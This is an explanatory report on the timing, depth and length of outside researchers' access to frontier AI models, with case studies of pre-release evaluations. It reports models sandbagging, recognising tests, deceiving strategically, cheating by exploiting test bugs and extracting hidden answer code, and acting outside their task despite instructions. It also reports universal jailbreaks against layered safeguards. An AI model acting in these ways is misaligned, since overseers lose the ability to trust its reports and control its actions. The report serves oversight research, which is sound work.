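# When outside researchers get access to frontier AI models: before, alongside or after paying customers

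## What are the possible orders of access?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A few companies build such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They mostly keep the models on their own servers and sell access over the internet. Outsiders who want to study a new model before it goes on sale, for example to measure how much it would help someone plan a cyberattack, need the developer to give them access. The developer may do so weeks before launch or on launch day, or it may make no arrangement, in which case they have to buy access like any other customer.

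The timing of access affects how developers can use outside researchers' findings. An evaluator who discovers a dangerous ability before launch gives the developer a reason to hold the model back or strengthen its safeguards against harmful use (refusal training, filters, monitoring and account checks). If the evaluator discovers it a month after launch, customers already have it. But Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, argued that auditors have to work both before and after launch, because some effects may not be detectable before people use a system and can be hard to trace back to it afterwards.

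### From training run to retirement

While training a model, a developer saves copies called checkpoints. Once a checkpoint is good enough, the company's staff start using it for coding and research. This internal deployment often begins long before anyone outside has seen the model. A limited release to chosen organisations may come next, and then general availability, when any customer who accepts the terms can use or buy the model. After that, the developer keeps changing the product and eventually retires it.

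Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview went through the first part of this path in early 2026. Anthropic began using an early version internally on 24 February. Six weeks later, on 7 April, it published the model's *System Card* (2026), the document in which a developer reports its tests and safeguards. *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology (IST), reports that Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour before letting it work more widely as an agent inside the company. It also reports that nearly all the severe incidents Anthropic recorded involved earlier internal versions. An outsider who tested only the finished model would have had little chance of seeing these incidents.

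The later stages, limited release and general availability, sometimes run at the same time. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced two forms of a single underlying model on 9 November. Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards around cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users, while organisations working in those fields can apply for Mythos 5.2. The previous pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, was then ten weeks old, which shows how quickly a new version can supersede the one researchers have studied.

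Outside researchers can get access at any of these points, but most have gotten it either shortly before launch or after the model went on sale. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) reports that, until recently, outsiders usually tested the final checkpoint shortly before public release. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024) found that most external research took place once a model was on sale. Some outsiders have had access earlier. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) lists tests on models still internal to a company, and the first embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with access close to that of its staff, also began work in 2026.

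### Before, alongside and after

Outside researchers can get access to a model before, alongside or after paying customers. Researchers who get access first do pre-deployment testing, and the time they have for it is the access window. If researchers get access alongside customers, both groups receive the model on the same day, though researchers may also get a discount or a higher usage limit. If researchers get access after customers, paying users have the model for some time before anyone independent can study it.

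Researchers can get access before some customers and after others, because a limited release gives different groups of customers access on different dates. A university laboratory that gets a model on the day of general availability gets it at the same time as ordinary buyers, but weeks or months after partner companies. An evaluator with access before launch is ahead of every customer but may still be well behind the developer's own engineers. A description of access as "before" therefore always needs to say before whom.

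Outside researchers can also get access to the same model at different times. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reported at launch that METR, a nonprofit evaluator, had tested the model and reached findings consistent with Anthropic's view of the model's ability to speed up AI research. METR therefore had access before or alongside the first customers. Anyone else who wanted to check that view had to wait for the product's release.

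### Who the outsiders are

An external evaluator is any person or organisation outside the developer that tests a model. Some, such as METR and Apollo Research, specialise in this work. They want to test early enough to influence a launch and to be free to say what they found. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than 100 people, asks that evaluators keep full editorial control, take no payment that depends on their findings, and disclose what kind of access they had. Without that disclosure, a reader cannot tell a thorough examination from a brief one.

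Governments also test models. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) want access before release so they can warn their governments of new risks. Harrington and Vermeulen recount that in 2023 five large developers voluntarily agreed to let the British institute test models before deployment for misuse, effects on society, autonomy and the strength of safeguards.

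Some academics study the models themselves and need a version that stays the same long enough to repeat an experiment. Others want a model as a tool for mathematics or chemistry. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) reported a scheme for the second group, which gives researchers OpenAI's most advanced models through 2027 and lets each of them invite four collaborators. Schemes for either group are called researcher access programs. Giving many academics free accounts is good for science, but it is weak evidence that anyone is examining the model.

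Partner companies mostly want to use the model, and they use it to examine their own software. They got Mythos Preview early for defensive reasons. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic feared that attackers would use the next generation of models against the software behind banks, hospitals and power grids, and wanted software companies and security researchers to find and patch the vulnerabilities first. Partners are not asked to look for problems in the model itself, though they may well notice something odd while using it.

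Harrington and Vermeulen also distinguish "second-party" research, which the developer authorises and helps with, from "third-party" research, which is fully independent. For a model that exists only on the developer's servers, the distinction largely depends on whether the model has launched. Nobody can test it before launch without permission, so all early testing is second-party. Harrington and Vermeulen found that such testing came with strong expectations of confidentiality and tended to follow the developer's own concerns. Researchers cannot pick questions that the developer would not have picked until the model is generally available.

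### Depth, information and length of time

Evaluators who get early access may still get poor access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., January 2026) separates three things that "access" usually lumps together: what an evaluator can do with the model, what the developer tells the evaluator about it, and how long the evaluation may last.

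They grade the first of these by depth. Black-box access lets an evaluator send inputs and read outputs but not see the model's internals. The developer may also provide several checkpoints, a "helpful-only" version that hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests, a view of the model's written reasoning, or a way to turn off the safety filters. Grey-box access exposes some of the internals. The evaluator can see the probability the model gives to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and some of its activations (the numbers a network computes while it processes an input). The evaluator can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on data the evaluator chooses. White-box access exposes all of the internals, including the gradients, which show how small changes to the model's parameters would alter its performance on a given objective.

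Deeper access helps evaluators measure rare behaviour that they could miss by looking only at outputs. Suppose a model gives a particular harmful reply once in a thousand attempts. An evaluator with only black-box access who asks a thousand times has about a 37 percent chance (0.999 to the power 1,000) of never seeing it. An evaluator with token probabilities can work out how likely that reply is without waiting for it to appear. Deeper access also helps evaluators find backdoors, which are hidden triggers that switch on some behaviour. Charnock and colleagues consider these very hard to find from outputs alone, even for someone who has the complete training data. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) likewise treats tests on outputs alone as insufficient for a rigorous safety assessment. But deeper access creates security risks, because token probabilities can reveal a model's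 size and design, and a leaked list of weaknesses in its filters would help an attacker.

The information a developer can give evaluators covers the training data, how it sets up the model for customers, its own test results and its safeguards. Some of this takes little effort to share and changes how evaluators interpret a result. For example, if a model fails to answer a dangerous question, the evaluator needs to know whether the model lacks the ability or has standing instructions to refuse.

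The third aspect, which the paper calls the evaluation time frame, is the length of the access window. A longer window leaves more time to rerun failed tests and to do elicitation, which means prompting, tooling or fine-tuning a model so that a test shows its full ability. According to Charnock and colleagues, deeper access or fuller information can make up for part of a short window, since token probabilities, for example, give a firm estimate from fewer samples. But they do not think one aspect can replace another. An evaluator with only a few days, for instance, will not get through a thousand pages of documentation.

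They also group the aspects into three Access Levels. The lowest combines black-box access with minimal information, the middle one grey-box access with substantial information, and the highest white-box access with comprehensive information. They assume at least 20 business days for all three. In January they judged the middle level clearly achievable for the large developers.

The taxonomy ranks access by depth and addresses order only at its lowest level, described as "no external access before deployment", where evaluators have to use the commercial product. That product's safeguards can hide what the model is able to do, and usage limits may leave too few samples for a reliable figure. So far, the deepest outside work has come after release, while work before release has been mostly black-box. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no external evaluator who had tried white-box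 methods on a closed model. The studies that showed the value of those methods used models that had already been released for anyone to download.

### How gated access began

In Solaiman's survey of systems from 2018 to 2022, developers tended towards openness until OpenAI's GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters, after which closed or restricted language models became more common. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*. It published only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters (it gave the figure as 117 million at the time), and withheld the full model out of concern that people would use it to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. In May it adopted staged release, which meant publishing larger versions one by one with time in between to study each, and partnership-based sharing, which gave selected researchers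 the larger versions before the public. It released versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters in May and August, and the full model in November.

This was an early and fairly clear case of researchers getting access first, though they came before the general public rather than paying customers, since OpenAI was not yet selling anything. By August four institutions had the unreleased full model, and OpenAI listed their research topics. Cornell University studied how easily machine-written disinformation deceives people, and a centre on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied how extremists could use the model. The University of Oregon worked on tests for bias. The University of Texas at Austin studied whether statistical methods can still detect text from fine-tuned versions of the model. OpenAI said that a partner's finding might change its plan to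 publish.

In November OpenAI reported findings from two of its partners, Cornell and Middlebury. Cornell's survey respondents gave text from the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version already public and 6.07 for the one before that. OpenAI cited the small increase over the public version as a reason to release the full model. Middlebury had shown that GPT-2 could be fine-tuned to write propaganda for four different ideologies, but OpenAI released the model anyway. The partners' work did enter into the decision, but the finding that OpenAI said had influenced it supported what the company already planned to do. Withholding the model had also become less useful, because by August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. MIT Technology Review noted in August 2019 that several researchers outside the partnerships had also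 started working on detecting machine-written text.

The order changed with GPT-3. In June 2020 OpenAI (2020) offered the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send text to a model on the developer's servers and get text back. OpenAI chose a private beta over general availability because it could not foresee every use, and because access through an API, unlike a published file, can be cut off. Researchers from Middlebury, who had received access to GPT-2 before the public, joined the GPT-3 beta alongside the first customers, including companies such as Reddit and Quizlet. OpenAI also ran an academic access program that gave priority to work on fairness and representation. By September the program had tens of thousands of applicants and could accept very few of them. That same month OpenAI (2020) licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's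 own products. Nearly all the kinds of access that developers offer in 2026 already existed in some form.

The theory comes from *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022), which describes a model as both a file that people can copy and a tool that they can use. A developer can set conditions if it lets people use the tool without giving them the file, but it permanently gives up control if it hands the file over. Structured access means controlling the interaction by limiting how people use the model and preventing them from altering or copying it to get around those limits. Shevlane gave GPT-3 as an early example but excluded GPT-2, because OpenAI had only chosen which files to publish and when, and anyone who downloaded one could do as they liked with it.

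Shevlane raises the objection that this gives a great deal of power to developers, who have a commercial interest in the outcome. He replies that publishing a model gives more people the freedom to use it but gives nobody a say in how others use it. He also replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules of access, including a minimum for outside researchers. The second reply matters more for researchers, but it depends on somebody setting such rules. Shevlane also points out that developers can control access and still let researchers study a model in depth. A developer could run a researcher's analysis tool on the model and return only the results, or give trusted researchers a deeper interface of their own.

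Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, then asked what such an interface would need. They reviewed published safety research to see which forms of access it had relied on, and interviewed AI researchers. Simple sampling was enough for many evaluations at the time. But researchers were dropping some projects because they lacked access, especially projects on behaviour that appears only in the most capable models, and having too little information about a model often kept them from explaining its behaviour. Bucknall and Trager proposed "research APIs" that would offer token probabilities, fine-tuning and sets of related models that differ only in, for example, size. They also wanted old versions to stay available after newer ones come out, because research on a model otherwise ends when the model is retired.

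| Order | Who has access | Which version | What a finding can still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers before customers | Evaluators, institutes and academics whom the developer chooses | Checkpoints, helpful-only versions or a near-final model | Whether, when and to whom the developer releases the model, and with which safeguards; with very early access, also training and internal use |
| Researchers alongside customers | Anyone who accepts the terms, or everyone in the same private beta | The product, usually with its safeguards on | Safeguards, terms of use and how fast access widens |
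| Researchers after customers | Researchers who had to wait for a limited release to widen, or for money or a place in a program | The product as it stands by then, or an older version if the developer keeps it running | Repairs, new restrictions or withdrawal, and the plans for the next model |

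## What can evaluators find in the time they get before release?

Running the tests is only part of an evaluation before release. The evaluator and the developer first agree on a contract, and the developer provides access to the model. The evaluator then adapts its tests to the model, works on elicitation, reruns whatever failed and drafts its findings. The developer reviews the draft before the model launches. If access comes late and the launch date doesn't move, the evaluator has less time for testing.

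### From contract to launch

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers typically grant access to non-public information through custom contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Developers can also substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. OpenAI published excerpts from its terms in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Evaluators sign a non-disclosure agreement and must submit any publication to OpenAI for written approval. Confidential information includes the outputs of any model that OpenAI has not released by the planned publication date. An evaluator who finds a dangerous ability a week before launch therefore needs OpenAI's permission to warn the public.

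OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that surveyed developers about their safety practices, that evaluators may publish without approval if they run their tests on the released model. Results from tests run before release still need approval. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors regardless of their results, and some decline. METR takes no payment for its evaluations but accepts free access and tokens, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

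Once the contract is in place, the developer decides what access to give. By default, OpenAI gives evaluators models it intends for the public, and it adds deeper access, such as a helpful-only version, where it thinks the test requires it. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning and a guide to setting up OpenAI's harness, the software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps. OpenAI also answered a questionnaire about the model.

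Next the evaluator has to get its tests to work on the model. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, had trouble with this when it tested two early checkpoints of GPT-5.5 in April 2026. In one of its test suites, a model has to design proteins with specialist software. OpenAI had switched off its content filters for SecureBio, but the model still refused most of these tasks, and SecureBio could draw few conclusions from the rest. Sometimes the model declined, offered a harmless alternative and then supplied much of the original answer anyway, so a count of refusals would have been misleading. CAISI and UK AISI had an easier time with the same model because OpenAI gave both of them a checkpoint with reduced refusals.

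Elicitation and reruns take up most of the remaining time. UK AISI tested GPT-5.5 on a simulated attack on a corporate network, a 32-step exercise that it estimated would take an expert 20 hours. The model completed the attack in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate is one in ten, an evaluator with time for only three attempts would see all three fail 73 percent of the time (0.9 to the power 3), and all ten attempts would fail 35 percent of the time. UK AISI also capped each attempt at 100 million tokens, and performance was still improving up to the cap, so its result is better read as a lower bound on what the model can do.

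OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's draft report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential material, and METR changed no conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, but also called it "an excellent step forward".

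### What short windows leave out

Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with one to three weeks can often identify only obvious vulnerabilities. In that time, evaluators can run public benchmarks and try known ways of prompting the model, but they usually can't design a new test, adapt an old one, build custom tooling for the model or rerun tests that failed. They can still report a score, but it reflects tests built for earlier models and a first attempt at drawing out the model's abilities. If the model fails because it lacked a suitable tool or the test environment broke, the failure looks the same as a lack of ability. A short evaluation can therefore produce a false negative, in which the test misses a dangerous ability that the model has.

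False positives happen too. More time lets evaluators recheck an alarming result before it goes into a report.

Evaluators with little time can more easily show that a problem exists than rule one out. Apollo Research had less than a week with a checkpoint of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found evidence that it sometimes underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5, which was enough to run its existing test of practical virology. The model scored 52 percent, higher than any other model SecureBio had tested and higher than every human expert who had taken the test. SecureBio did not systematically test whether users could get round the model's safeguards, possibly for lack of time, and reported that it remained uncertain on this point.

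A short test can make safeguards look stronger than they are, as happened with GPT-5's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI reported that FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, spent 80 hours over one week trying to break them. FAR.AI found several partial weaknesses but no jailbreak (a prompt or technique that defeats safeguards) that got past every layer and still produced good answers. UK AISI found one that evaded all the layers. It had a longer collaboration with OpenAI, but time was not the only difference. UK AISI also had access to prototype versions of the safeguards and to the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations.

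Longer windows also have drawbacks. Charnock and colleagues list staff time at the developer, a possible delay to the launch, and the chance that the model will change so much during the evaluation that the results describe an outdated version. A longer window isn't always better, because the time needed depends on the work. An evaluator that only has to run a finished set of benchmarks may need a few days, while one that must build a new experiment may need months.

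### How long the windows have been

Specialist evaluators rarely tested models before release until the middle of 2024. METR, then called ARC Evals, tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 in the first half of 2023 and then seems to have had no special access for about a year. The next report it lists as made in partnership with a developer, on GPT-4o, came in August 2024, almost three months after that model's launch. Google DeepMind was an exception, giving outside groups an early version of Gemini 1.5 Pro for "a number of weeks" in 2024 and letting them turn off its safety filters.

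In 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was cutting the time for safety tests. EA Crux Project's *Lab Behavior & Industry*, an online wiki page, summarizes the reported change as a drop from more than six months for GPT-4 to less than a week for o3. It also quotes one evaluator who told the newspaper that testing had been more thorough when the technology was less important. OpenAI has given longer times for o3. Its system card lists 15 days for METR's work, and OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in a survey that the longest continuous access for any external evaluator had been more than two weeks. Both accounts may be right, since some testers could have had days while METR had weeks. The GPT-4 figure is also a poor baseline, because OpenAI began recruiting outside experts about seven months before that launch but did not say how long any of them could use the model. In the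 same survey, xAI said it had commissioned no independent tests before release.

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* is the most convenient collection of dates. miclchen compiled it with Claude Opus 4.6, then spot-checked and corrected it. It covers only evaluations with a published duration, so it may not represent the industry. The table separates how long an evaluator could use the model from how long it is known to have worked. A dash means the sources in that row give no figure.

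| Model and launch | Evaluator | Access | Work | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | METR | From 3 September | Ended 9 September | miclchen |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | – | Mostly one week | miclchen |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | – | miclchen |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | – | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | miclchen |
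| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | METR | From 10 July | Three weeks | miclchen; OpenAI |
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | FAR.AI | – | 80 hours over one week | OpenAI |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 | UK AISI and Apollo Research | Less than a week; UK AISI from 22 September | – | miclchen; Charnock and colleagues |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | From 4 November | Two weeks | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | UK AISI | – | 8 days from 13 November | miclchen |
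| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | CAISI | One week | At least 2–3 days of attacks on the model | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | – | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | CAISI | One week | – | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | Apollo Research | Checkpoints on 24 and 26 January | No formal assessment | miclchen |
| GPT-5.5, 23 April 2026 | SecureBio | 2–9 April | About 22 hours of manual work, plus automated tests | SecureBio |
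| GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026 | METR | – | – | METR |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | METR | – | – | METR |

METR's time with OpenAI's models grew from days in 2024 to about three weeks for GPT-5, while UK AISI's time with Anthropic's models stayed at around a week and then fell to three working days.

Evaluators can have access to a model for much longer than their experts spend testing it. SecureBio's three experts spent about 22 hours between them talking to GPT-5.5, or roughly one working day each in an eight-day window. Automated tests could run for the rest of the window, but judging a model's advice takes an expert's time. OpenAI hired 19 people with doctorates in biology to look for jailbreaks in GPT-5 over ten days. They worked about 380 hours in total, or 20 each, and sent in 46 reports. OpenAI considered three of these specific enough to be useful in practice to someone making a weapon,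 and found that its monitor would have blocked them.

The time between the end of testing and the launch also matters, because that is when the developer can act on the findings. If UK AISI's eight days with Claude Opus 4.5 ran without a break, they ended on Thursday 20 November, and Anthropic launched the model the following Monday. That would have left one working day, which is enough to adjust a filter but hardly enough to retrain a model and test it again.

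For the models of autumn 2026, evaluators' results are easier to find than the dates of their access. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, a summary by the consultancy Futurum Group, reports that UK AISI found the model sometimes took actions outside its task, including simulated attacks on software suppliers, even after explicit instructions about the limits. Apollo Research found that it falsified data much less often than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it is hard to judge how much weight to give that reassuring result without knowing how long Apollo had access.

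### METR's three weeks with GPT-5

METR received its first checkpoint of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August, and the model launched on 7 August. METR therefore had 17 weekdays of evaluation, up to and including the day it shared those results, and 20 weekdays of access before the launch. The EU's code of practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, and METR's time reaches that figure only when counted up to the launch.

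METR assessed whether GPT-5 could cause a catastrophe by acting on its own. It considered three ways this could happen: the model could speed up AI research more than tenfold, mislead researchers about its abilities or sabotage their work, or copy itself and survive outside human control. METR mainly measured the model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs for software tasks that the model completes with a 50 percent success rate. It estimated 2 hours 15 minutes for GPT-5, against 1 hour 30 minutes for o3. The 95 percent confidence interval for GPT-5 was wide, from 65 minutes to 4 hours 30 minutes, but METR thought even the upper end was far short of what the three dangers would require.

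A low score means little if the model is deliberately underperforming (sandbagging). METR therefore used another model to search GPT-5's reasoning from 789 test runs for signs of sandbagging, and found no clear evidence of it. METR's staff also read some of the reasoning and saw that GPT-5 sometimes recognised that it was being tested. In one run it correctly named the METR exercise it was working on.

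METR also asked OpenAI for assurances that it could not have obtained by testing the model alone. OpenAI stated, among other things, that it had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities, that it had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and that it knew of no elicitation technique that would drastically improve performance. The last assurance saves an evaluator a lot of time, because the developer has had months to look for such techniques, but it also makes the conclusion depend on the developer's word. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says these answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. Beth Barnes, who runs METR, told Transformer in *GPT-5 is no slowdown* that better access and better evaluation methods had allowed a more meaningful test than for past models.

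METR tentatively concluded that all three dangers were unlikely. It expected this to hold for a somewhat better model too, up to an improvement about as large as the step from o3 to GPT-5. It wanted that margin because the best time to act on a serious risk would have passed before it got access, since OpenAI could already use the model internally and a thief could already steal it. METR got access four weeks before launch, which was good timing for protecting customers but late for these dangers.

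The same method gave a much weaker result a year later. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had evaluated with the same harness. Sol exploited bugs in the test environment, and in one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting cheating as failure gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with an interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours, and excluding those runs gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

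METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement. It still judged that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, but based this on benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend. METR did not blame a lack of time, and a few more days of the same tests would probably not have helped. It would have needed harder tasks that the model could not cheat on, and an evaluator has to build those before the access window opens.

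### Apollo Research and Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo Research studies scheming, which is when a model covertly pursues goals that its developer or user did not intend. Anthropic gave Apollo one checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January. The model launched on 5 February, twelve days after Apollo received the first checkpoint, but miclchen reports that Apollo indicated its actual testing window was shorter.

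Apollo concluded that it would need to develop further experiments, which "would have taken a significant amount of time". It gave no formal assessment before the model launched, and Anthropic reported this in the system card.

Apollo's work on other models suggests why its existing tests may not have been enough. Its tests put a model in a situation where it could benefit from deception and count how often it deceives. If the model recognises the test, it may behave well because it is honest or because it knows it is being watched. Apollo had already raised this concern about the low rates of deception in Claude Sonnet 4.5. It later found that GPT-5.5 voiced suspicion of an alignment test in 22.1 percent of samples, up from 17.3 percent for a pre-release checkpoint of GPT-5.4. In one sandbagging test the share was 52 percent. Repeating the same test can't separate honesty from awareness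 of being tested, so evaluators need a new kind of experiment. Charnock and colleagues expect a short access window to rule out designing one.

Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* lists 16 system cards that Apollo contributed to from August 2024 to July 2026, and Opus 4.6 is the only entry without an assessment. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex is listed under the same date, and Apollo reported results for it, including near-perfect scores on tests of the ability to sabotage AI research. So Apollo was able to assess at least one model that week, although two launches on the same day probably made its work harder.

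Declining was probably the most useful thing Apollo could do. A table of low deception rates would have looked reassuring, and readers would have had to find the caveats themselves. But the refusal had no visible effect on the launch date. An evaluator can say it needs more time, but under an arrangement like this the developer can launch anyway.

### When early findings changed something

OpenAI has written that outside assessments have shaped its deployment decisions. Its most concrete example concerns gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download. Anyone could also fine-tune the model for harmful purposes, so OpenAI did this itself to estimate the worst case. Few outsiders have the computing infrastructure to repeat that experiment, so OpenAI asked outside assessors to review its methods over several weeks, and it changed the fine-tuning process in response. It published which recommendations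 it had adopted and why it hadn't adopted the others. The review improved the evidence behind the launch, but OpenAI did not report that it changed the launch decision.

Early testing has had its clearest effects on safeguards. When OpenAI published the GPT-5 system card, it was still patching the jailbreak UK AISI had found, and it planned post-launch fixes for some of the weaknesses FAR.AI had reported. The tests prompted these repairs, but OpenAI did not necessarily finish them before customers got access.

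UK AISI had a larger effect on GPT-5.5. In six hours of expert work, it found a universal jailbreak, a single method that drew prohibited answers to every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then made several updates to the safeguards, but UK AISI could not verify the final setup because the version it received had a configuration problem. OpenAI reported that its separate campaigns with outside testers had confirmed that the launch version blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak those campaigns had found. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) objected that the public had only OpenAI's word for this. The objection seems fair, since UK AISI did not successfully retest the safeguards in the weeks before launch.

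For GPT-5.6, OpenAI described a routine of reproducing, fixing and retesting each jailbreak as testers report it, both before launch and afterwards.

Claude Mythos Preview is the most prominent recent case of a developer holding a model back from general release. Anthropic attributed that decision to the model's large increase in capabilities, so the case is not clear evidence that an outside evaluator's finding changed a launch.

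There are therefore only a handful of documented cases, nearly all from OpenAI, and they concern safeguards or test methods. The developer did not report in any of them that an outside evaluator's finding had delayed or stopped a release. Confidentiality may hide such delays, since the public would probably learn of one only if the developer chose to disclose it. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it has the final say over what goes into its system cards, and its contracts let it withhold approval to disclose anything an evaluator learned from an unreleased model.

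## Is the model that was tested the model that is sold?

Evaluators who start early give the developer more time to act on what they find, but they test a version that differs more from the product. In 2025 Apollo Research tested an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4 and found more strategic deception than in any frontier model it had studied before. The finding was useful because Anthropic could still train the model further, but it may not describe the model that customers got. A year later Apollo tested a "representative" final checkpoint of GPT-5.5. That result is better evidence about the product, but a developer that learns of a problem that late may have to delay the launch to retrain.

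### What can change

Training can continue after the evaluator's tests, and it can add abilities as well as remove faults. UK AISI published its pre-deployment results for Claude Mythos Preview and then received a newer checkpoint. The newer version was better at cyberattacks than those results indicated, and was the first to complete both of the institute's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack.

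The developer also builds a product around the model, including a system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's request. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) explains that these instructions include a policy on when the model must ask the user before a risky action, and that API customers can write their own. A test under OpenAI's policy therefore doesn't cover how the model behaves under a customer's looser one. Giving the model different tools can also reveal abilities that the original tests missed.

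Reasoning settings can also affect test results. GPT-5.5 Pro is the same underlying model as GPT-5.5 but does more computation in parallel before answering. OpenAI generally treats safety results for one as good evidence about the other. But on a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons, GPT-5.5 scored below the expert baseline of 80 percent, while GPT-5.5 Pro scored 81.67 percent.

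Safeguards can differ between two customers on the same day. OpenAI lets vetted security professionals do work with GPT-5.5 that it blocks for everyone else. It also trained GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, so that the company can adjust the model for users it flags as potentially high risk. An evaluator with one ordinary account won't see all of these versions.

Developers update models after launch, often under the same name. OpenAI writes in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that it is "continually iterating" on its models and that it uses recent snapshots of older ones in its comparisons. In April, OpenAI reported that 97.9 percent of GPT-5.5's responses to a set of difficult prompts about violent wrongdoing stayed within its policy, and in July it reported 94.0 percent. OpenAI warns that the tests also vary, so outsiders can't tell from these two figures whether the product got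 worse.

### UK AISI's tests of GPT-5.5

For its cyber tests of GPT-5.5, UK AISI had a checkpoint representative of the launch model as well as the one with reduced refusals. GPT-5.5 solved 90.5 percent of expert-level tasks that each test a narrow skill at least once in five attempts, the highest score UK AISI had recorded. GPT-5.4 had solved 71.4 percent. The margin of error was 12.9 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and 19.8 for GPT-5.4, so the ranges overlap and the size of the improvement is uncertain.

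GPT-5.5 completed the attack on the simulated corporate network in one of ten attempts. The record was three in ten, but GPT-5.4 had never completed it. GPT-5.5 failed on a second range that simulated an industrial control system. UK AISI judged that the model might be able to attack a small, weakly defended company network by itself once it had access, but added that its ranges lack many of the defences real networks have.

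The universal jailbreak that UK AISI found in six hours also worked in tasks where the model acts over many turns. Because of the configuration problem, UK AISI could not check the repaired safeguards before launch, and OpenAI relied on its other outside testers instead. OpenAI reported that later configurations had held up better against "previously observed jailbreak strategies", but did not specify whether these included UK AISI's. Transformer conceded that the new safeguards might be robust, and that monitoring and account bans gave further protection. It objected more broadly that developers have no obligation to listen to evaluators and alone decide what to release.

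Later evidence suggests that a successful retest would probably have found another jailbreak. UK AISI and OpenAI did several rounds of attack and repair on GPT-5.6, and UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. It had help that a real attacker would lack, including the exact wording of the policy and live feedback from the classifiers. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested.

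A retest would still have been worth doing, because some safeguards take much longer to break than others. The same report found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. The six-hour figure for GPT-5.5 applies to safeguards that OpenAI then changed, and a retest could have shown whether the new ones took much longer to break.

### Why findings about abilities carry over better

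A model gets most of its abilities from training, and a late checkpoint has little training left. Findings about what the checkpoint can do therefore often hold for the product, especially when the checkpoint succeeded at the task. If a near-final checkpoint completed a network attack, the launched model probably can too, unless something blocks it. A failure is weaker evidence, because a later checkpoint may succeed, as happened with Mythos Preview.

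The best version for measuring a model's abilities is one without safeguards. When a model refuses a task, the evaluator can't see what it could have done. That ability still matters because an attacker may find a jailbreak, or a thief may steal the model and remove its refusal training. CAISI's experts tested the launch version of GPT-5.5 and switched to the reduced-refusal version whenever it refused.

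A version of the model that lacks some safeguards is the wrong one for measuring them. Safeguards also have several parts that work together. GPT-5.5 is trained to refuse harmful cyber requests. A fast classifier picks out conversations about cybersecurity, and a second model reads the responses and blocks those it places in a high-risk category. OpenAI can also restrict or ban the account. If OpenAI changes how the second model sorts responses, that model may block an old jailbreak or let a new one through, even though GPT-5.5 itself stays the same.

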